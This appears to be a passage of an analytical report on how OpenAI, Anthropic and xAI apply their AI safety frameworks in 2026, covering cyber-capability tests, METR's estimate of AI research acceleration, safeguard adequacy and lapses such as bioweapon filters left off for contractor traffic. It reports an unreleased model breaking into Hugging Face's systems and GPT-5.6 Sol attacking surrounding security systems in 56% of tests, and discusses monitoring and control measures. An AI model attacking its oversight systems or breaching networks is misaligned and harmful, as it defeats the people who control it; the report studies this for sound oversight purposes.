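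Stronger evidence came in December from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which, unlike an earlier and weaker one, had no planted way in. The institute had spent five months building it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical.

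By the same arithmetic as for ten failures, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on that network, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring ability but makes the result a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with it. These caveats matter more for estimating real-world danger than for the rating, which concerns ability alone, though the head start leaves some doubt about how often the attacks would have succeeded without it.

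OpenAI's precautionary judgment in August therefore looks correct. If it had waited for the institute's results, it would have developed and released the model without treating it as Critical.

### From fixed tests to an argument about risk

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in its policy, but it still had to determine whether each new model was below its thresholds, and its staff set cut-offs in advance for many of the tests they used. Anthropic rewrote the policy in the same month that it released Opus 4.6. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), centres instead on the arguments in the company's risk reports.

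The main reason for the change was that yes-or-no tests had stopped being informative. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests meant to rule out automated research, yet Anthropic did not believe it could do a researcher's job. Neither "crossed" nor "not crossed" described this well, and the company wrote of "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". By making an argument instead, the company can weigh evidence that has no pass mark, such as how people have used a model, what mistakes it makes, and how well the safeguards work. GovAI noted another stated reason, that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold. The company may find it easier to be candid if such a declaration no longer forces a halt.

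Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of its system card, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons and had saturated many of the tests. Anthropic still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, but acknowledged that this involved judgement calls. Disclosing that the model had probably crossed the weapons threshold is more informative than a bare "not crossed" would have been. However, the overall conclusion is harder to check because no particular score would have contradicted it.

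Critics can object that a developer cannot fail a test that nobody fixed in advance. A reviewer can find a developer's argument weak without being able to say that the company has broken a rule. In its review of the February risk report, for example, METR found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning, including its neglect of the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds.

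The old cut-offs had not bound Anthropic very tightly either. When Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them, the company kept its verdict and used a survey to support it. Anthropic could defend this, since passing a rule-out test does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it means the new policy gave up less than it might seem to have. Outsiders did lose a visible signal. Because Anthropic had set the cut-offs beforehand, anyone reading the system card could see that the model had exceeded most of them and that the company had changed its evidence.

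The timing of the rewrite fits both explanations for loose criteria. Anthropic relaxed its approach just as its models approached the thresholds, as a company seeking convenience would. But it had already published evidence that its tests no longer worked, and METR's review suggests that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research was correct.

A developer could keep some of the rigor of fixed tests by stating in advance which results would defeat its argument. Anthropic could have announced before surveying its staff that three or more yes answers would prevent it from ruling out that the threshold had been crossed. Staff could still have changed their answers afterwards, but the company would have had to explain why it was counting the second answers instead of the first.

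## The dispute over whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research

If a company's models speed up its research, it may get better models sooner and use those to speed up the research again. Outsiders would have less and less time to check each model before the next one arrived. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this danger, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In 2026 METR examined much of the evidence behind the company's verdicts on automated research, including confidential data, so readers can compare a developer's reading of a criterion with that of an informed outsider.

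### Twice as fast as what

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the July 2026 version of the threshold as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that this faster progress is plausibly caused by AI automating the research, rather than by faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

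A doubling of the pace is a more precise threshold than most, but progress in capabilities has no natural unit. A company could measure it by benchmark scores, the length of the tasks its models can finish, or the computing power it saves through better algorithms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers another quantity, the share of AI research that AI performs.

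Measures of researchers' output give much larger numbers than measures of progress. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

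Cotra explains why researchers have to speed up far more than overall progress does. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If each has supplied half of the growth so far, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays constant, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

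Cotra estimated that AI would initially have had to multiply labour by four to nine to double the pace of progress, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. She thought the figure needed today might be about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, used somewhat different assumptions and estimated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress 1.75 times faster. On either calculation, doubling researchers' speed would leave a company well below Anthropic's threshold.

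Whether the pace of progress has doubled can also depend on the past period used for comparison. Suppose that, before AI helped much, an index of capabilities rose at 12 points a year for a year and then at 18 points a year for six months, and that it now rises at 30 points a year. Progress is now 2.1 times as fast as the average over the whole earlier period (14 points a year), which crosses the threshold, but only 1.7 times as fast as in the faster six months. Under Anthropic's wording, the faster six months is the right comparison, but only if six months is long enough to count as "sustained".

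It is also unclear how confident an assessor must be that the pace has doubled, and how much of the increase must be due to AI. The word "expect" needs a time limit too. Without one, a company that forecast steady acceleration would meet the threshold immediately, however slow its current pace.

### METR's objections to the February report

METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence, chiefly the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, inadequate. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of the effect on their own work. It was even more sceptical when the question was what a model could do with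 better tools and the respondents had spent little time with that model.

The argument also had problems that a better survey would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not fully automated the work, even if progress had become many times faster. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but Anthropic had not compared how soon AI was likely to take over the work in each field.

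METR published two versions of its review. The first objected to the miscounted survey answer and, less seriously, to the report's omission of the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, so leaving out the word slightly overstated what the answers had ruled out. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it dropped the objections from the second version. It kept its overall judgement because the corrections would make the text more accurate without adding evidence about the risk.

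METR advised Anthropic to look for earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency or changes in research spending. The July threshold partly addresses this because it directly concerns the pace of progress. The idea was not entirely new, since in April Redwood Research had already described Anthropic as using a twofold threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's August risk report includes an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report.

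### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its main products and systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The confidential version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

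A year's progress at the old pace takes about 182 days at exactly twice that pace and about 185 days at 1.97 times. No method available to Anthropic or METR could reliably detect a difference of three days, so the figure did not justify telling the public that the pace had less than doubled. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Anthropic's public sentence included the finding of low risk but left out METR's doubt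 about the threshold.

The public sentence may also have been about a slightly different quantity. As Benzinga reported it, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while the July threshold is based on a comparison with an earlier period. If discoveries are becoming harder to make, as Cotra assumes, progress without AI would now be slower than it used to be. AI could then double that slower pace, and progress might still be less than twice as fast as before. Hiring more researchers would have the opposite effect, raising progress above its old rate without AI.

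### METR's own estimate

METR then made its own estimate of the acceleration. Its staff worked with Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine only part of METR's case.

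The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The other figures in the table show how much the answer depends on the analysis.

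| Acceleration | Basis | Time needed for a year's earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of the index | 6.3 months |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 8.0 to 4.3 months |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Range across other ways of analysing the data | 10.9 to 4.1 months |
| 1.4 | Analysis that includes other developers' models | 8.6 months |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | 6 months |

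The confidence interval includes two, so on this analysis METR could neither show that the pace had doubled nor rule it out. Whether that called for action depends on the burden of proof. The interval also understates the total uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range comes from varying the assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

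The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with a doubling. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', so the comparison with other companies could hide some of Anthropic's real improvement. The first explanation casts doubt on the 1.9, while the second supports using Anthropic's models alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats the low figure as an important limitation but still considers the central finding significant.

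METR's comparison also differs from the policy's because it used the average rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch during that period. If so, Anthropic's fastest sustained rate would be higher than the average, and the ratio relevant to the threshold would be below 1.9.

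METR's result depended heavily on unreleased models, so a reader who had only the public models could not have reproduced it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He considers that explanation untenable given the unreleased models, which also raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Another recent system card had put it at 1.5 or more.

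A one-time jump may still explain part of the doubling. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. The data also fitted a jump with Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. Over a single year, the two descriptions can be hard to tell apart. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year, a pace 1.63 times as fast would add about 24 points, and a one-time jump of 5 points would bring the total to 29, nearly double the old figure. The following year would add only 24 points unless something else changed. One reader's refit is weak evidence against METR, which had seen far more data, but progress can double for a year without the underlying trend doubling.

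METR nevertheless judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. It was also unsure how well gains on these tasks carry over to open-ended work, and models were already scoring near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. The threshold refers to "overall" progress, so anyone applying it has to decide whether an index of gradable tasks is an adequate measure.

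According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their conclusion. Outsiders still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the explanation that Anthropic's second condition specifically excludes. It was less sure about other non-AI factors, which had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

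Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. That view matters for the verdict because Anthropic's threshold excludes "other inputs", such as a larger staff.

METR's two central figures are that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI's share is then 72% of the old rate, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace at the same share, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. Anthropic's policy appears to require only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling. A factor that explains most of an increase would normally qualify, but a developer that wanted a stricter reading could base one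 on the same wording.

The polls in which staff reported working 12 times faster do little to settle the dispute. Cotra thought they agreed surprisingly well with her estimate that AI might have multiplied labour by about ten. But METR treated them as very loose evidence, and it had already found in its trials that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Faster work also doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher can prepare ten experiments in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the computing power to run them.

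### Anthropic's declaration in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In the first week of November, Cotra reports, the company stated in its S-1 (the registration document US regulators require before such a sale) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

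Anthropic's assessment changed from "not yet" to "met" in three months. The company may have rounded an awkward figure down in August and corrected it once an outside assessor was about to expose the difference. The best evidence for this is a sentence kept out of the public report, in which Anthropic told METR that it had plausibly exceeded the factor of two. The public was told that it had not reached it. Anthropic has defended its redactions as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable ground for withholding details of its algorithms, but it is difficult to see how a competitor could have used an admission that the company was unsure whether it had reached the factor of two.

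Honest uncertainty better explains the estimate itself. Anthropic's central figure in August was below two, and the company thought it was more likely too high than too low. METR had newer models and months of access, and its main analysis of the index also came out below two. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote after METR's assessment that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic had also given METR the private report and allowed it to describe the discrepancy, which a company intent on hiding its estimate would be unlikely to do.

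The two explanations therefore account for different parts of the episode. Anthropic probably believed its best guess, and immature measurement methods explain much of the disagreement about the number. They do not explain why the public summary was more confident than the private one. Anthropic already had the more accurate wording and could have published it without better methods. Omitting it made the verdict more reassuring, although METR agreed that the risk was low, which suggests that the omission did little harm in this case.

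Anthropic's November declaration did not withdraw its August statement that it had not yet doubled its pace. If Anthropic met the threshold only because of the progress it expected, the August statement could still have been correct. If Cotra is right that the observed acceleration was enough, Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier, possibly before the August report. The policy treats observed and expected progress alike, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without determining when it had crossed it.

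## When a mitigation counts as adequate

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. It justified the release by concluding that Astra's safeguards were adequate. Once a model is over a threshold, what the company may do with it depends on whether the company judges its safeguards adequate, and the criteria for that judgment are often worded more loosely than the threshold.

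### What the frameworks require

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the plausible ways the model could cause such harm, choose safeguards against each, and set an "efficacy threshold" for how well each safeguard must work. They may argue that the model will refuse to help even a determined attacker, that monitoring will stop abusers before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards together are enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the risk that remains.

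Efficacy thresholds could make the standard precise, but the framework gives no figures for them and lists safeguards only as examples. ailabwatch objected that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" would apply to any level of dangerous capability.

In its separate framework for regulators, OpenAI asks whether the "residual risk", the risk left after safeguards, is acceptable. The company must write down why it considers the risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. This is useful because it makes the company consider in advance what would change its mind. But OpenAI does not promise to publish the justification.

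For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025, including classifiers (AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers). It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

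These requirements mix four standards, each of which a developer could meet while leaving people in danger.

| Standard | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A listed measure is in place | OpenAI's security controls for High models, such as multi-factor authentication | The measure works badly or does not cover everyone |
| A measured failure rate is below a limit | xAI's limit on how often a model answers forbidden questions | The test is easier than a real attack |
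| The remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"; Anthropic's "strong argument" | The developer tolerates more risk than the public would |
| The risk is no higher than rivals already create | OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on competitors | The developers are dangerous together |

Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a filter that stops 95% of the dangerous uses reduces that chance to 1 in 20,000. The developer could call the filter adequate because it is in place, because it meets a 5% limit on failures, or because a rival sells a similar, riskier model with no filter. But if the public would tolerate only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the remaining risk is five times what the public would tolerate.

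To judge whether a risk is acceptable, a developer needs an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave some of the estimate for novel biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the weapon's existence would lead to its use at 5% to 20% per decade. For one group, these figures multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. For ten groups, the total would be between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, a 400-fold range.

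Mowshowitz thought several of these inputs were too low. He also knew of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. Without one, readers can't tell which part of such a range would get which label, or at what point Anthropic would call the risk unacceptable.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause.

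Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a danger that already exists. If it relies on that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

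Competitors' conduct can also make Anthropic stricter. Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, delaying its own work if necessary. It is unclear whether any existing model triggers these commitments, because Anthropic's November declaration about the automated research threshold relied on expected progress.

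The main argument for such clauses is that one company's caution may protect nobody, because attackers can use a rival's similar model with weaker filters.

Strict unilateral rules can also distort a company's judgement of its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. His remark appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

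The pressure was partly intentional, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed such policies with METR in 2023, lists as the policies' first goal creating "forcing functions" that make developers work urgently on reducing risk. A company has a strong reason to build good safeguards if it cannot release a model without them, but less reason if a rival's carelessness can exempt it from that requirement. Gallagher also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost of keeping them.

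Comparing a company with its rivals, like comparing a model with its predecessor, can hide a large total risk. If ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add one percentage point.

OpenAI's conditions answer some of this criticism. OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, so two companies with the same clause could not take turns lowering their safeguards below each other's. But the condition still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet this condition. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that one. Comparing safeguards is also hard because companies keep many of the details secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often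 lack the information to tell whether its own commitments about competitors apply.

### What xAI's limits would establish

xAI comes closest to a purely numerical standard. Its August 2025 framework, which it may have revised since, allowed the company to deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", meaning requests it ought to refuse, and was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone who has the scores can check whether a model met these limits.

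But meeting the limit on restricted queries would establish very little unless we knew what the queries were. Suppose a set of 1,000 contains 40 about biological weapons, and the model answers those 40 and refuses the rest. Its answer rate is 4%, so it passes, even though it answered every question that could contribute to a catastrophe. A test using plainly worded requests would also reveal little about how the model responds to people who work hard to get an answer.

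The limit on dishonesty is even less directly related to the danger it is meant to measure, loss of control over a model. An honest model could still take a destructive action, and a model might often lie about trivial matters without being able to escape human control. xAI would need to show that dishonesty on MASK predicts dangerous conduct, and that the danger becomes tolerable at a dishonesty rate near 50%.

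xAI's conduct soon exposed another problem. Gallagher reports that, a week after publishing the framework, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act as agents. The limit was exact, but xAI still had leeway over which models it covered.

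xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that score would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so xAI could not have ruled out a true rate above its limit.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cyberattack capability. The Midas Project alleged that the company had not implemented the misalignment safeguards its framework required.

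The dispute is about a few lines of OpenAI's framework. At the High level for cyberattack, the framework requires safeguards that meet its High standard against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The requirement contains no further condition. But in the next column, which describes the danger, OpenAI says a model that could bypass its technical controls would be a threat "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

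OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but it acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

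Other parts of the framework support the critics. In the framework's entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI promises a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in any of the main risk areas. An appendix lists five arguments a company could use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. One is that tests show the model cannot act autonomously. If models without autonomy were exempt from the standard, OpenAI would not need that argument to satisfy it. If OpenAI could not test for autonomy reliably, it could not use the argument with much confidence and would have had to rely on one of the other four, such as close oversight of the model's actions.

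OpenAI's reading is still a plausible account of what it intended, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to cause severe harm by itself. The requirement also concerns large-scale internal use, not public release, so a breach would depend on how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model. Anyone could read the framework and the safety report and form a view, but OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. As Gallagher notes, no independent body existed to settle the dispute before the release.

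### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Unlike the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, Anthropic's largest known lapse did not arise from unclear wording. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it committed to running classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that until April 2026 those classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models.

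The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but according to Anthropic, many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. The fault also prevented the system from recording suspicious traffic, so reviewers had nothing to alert them.

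Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people had been asked to test the safeguards. Staff read a random 30 of those 378 and all of the remaining 62. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

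This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it has gaps. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at 95% confidence. The number of dangerous transcripts that Sonnet 5 failed to flag is more uncertain. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would not help much, because misuse would be so rare among millions of exchanges. A better check would be to plant transcripts known to be dangerous and count how many the model flagged.

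Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Its February risk report had not covered the feedback platforms, so Anthropic changed its rating of the chemical and biological risk as of February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

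The episode shows why a filter's measured failure rate cannot establish that the protection as a whole is adequate. If a filter covers a fraction *c* of traffic and misses a fraction *f* of the dangerous requests it sees, and dangerous requests are spread evenly, the share that gets through is:

(1 − *c*) + *cf*

If a filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 98% of traffic, about 3% of dangerous requests get through, two-thirds of them without being checked. This average assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic, so an attacker who found the gap and sent requests through it would succeed much more often. Finding the gap requires checking which traffic the filter runs on, because testing the filter more thoroughly would not reveal it.

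Anthropic's own staff could check that, but evidently did not for eleven months. In April 2026, the company learned from an outside tip of a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

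Outsiders cannot repeat the review because the transcripts are private. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz welcomed the company's candour but thought the trust should at least request an external review next time.

### Astra's safeguards before release

OpenAI's framework does not describe adequate safeguards for a Critical model. It requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

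OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. According to OpenAI, monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The system was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish that the alert was a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

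On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using it to attack hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain any harmful action the model takes on its own. Unlike in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI did not make the second requirement depend on a separate finding of long-range autonomy. Both requirements are goals with no specified level of performance, so it is debatable whether they amount to a specified Critical standard. OpenAI had also resumed some of Astra's training before it published them.

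OpenAI did publish measurements, including the rise in refusals on its cyberattack prompts. It also reported a test that gave models extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

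OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The results clearly favour Astra over its predecessor, but OpenAI did not state in the announcement the efficacy thresholds that the framework calls for. Without them, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if Astra had refused 85% of the cyberattack prompts instead of 91.5%. xAI did publish a limit, but it was too weak to mean much.

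The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is the failure rate of only one safeguard, the model's own refusals. OpenAI also used classifiers, applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. A combined failure rate for all these layers would have been more relevant to the verdict, though much harder to produce.

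Astra's perfect scores are also hard to interpret without the number of tests, since even 100 tests without an attempt could not rule out a true attempt rate of just under 3%. OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident, so a good result was better evidence that OpenAI had dealt with that kind of failure than that it would catch a new one.

Before release, outsiders had to rely on the results OpenAI chose to share, although the company used external testers and promised more detail in the system card. The UK AI Security Institute later ran a test without the safeguards against cyberattack, so its results could not show whether the safeguards were adequate.

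### Whether anyone can be confident enough

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, raise the more basic objection that safety frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can have. A developer that calls a safeguard adequate for a dangerous model must believe that it understands how the model could cause a catastrophe and that its tests would reveal a failure. The developer may be wrong about both when a model is more capable than any before it, and a catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

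In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had again accidentally trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, which gave these critics some support. According to Mowshowitz, Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, commented that this "is not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence", though he also credited Anthropic with releasing the information. Whatever one believes about future AI, a company's confidence in harder safeguards deserves some doubt if it cannot reliably keep known material out of its training data.

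Developers can reply that they do not need complete confidence in any one safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection throughout a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and further protections against misuse and misalignment when the public uses it. Developers can test each layer and fix the weaknesses they find.

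There is good evidence that such testing is improving. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers with people who had competed for rewards to do the same. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human result in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic can therefore find more weaknesses before attackers do, although the result does not show how many remain.

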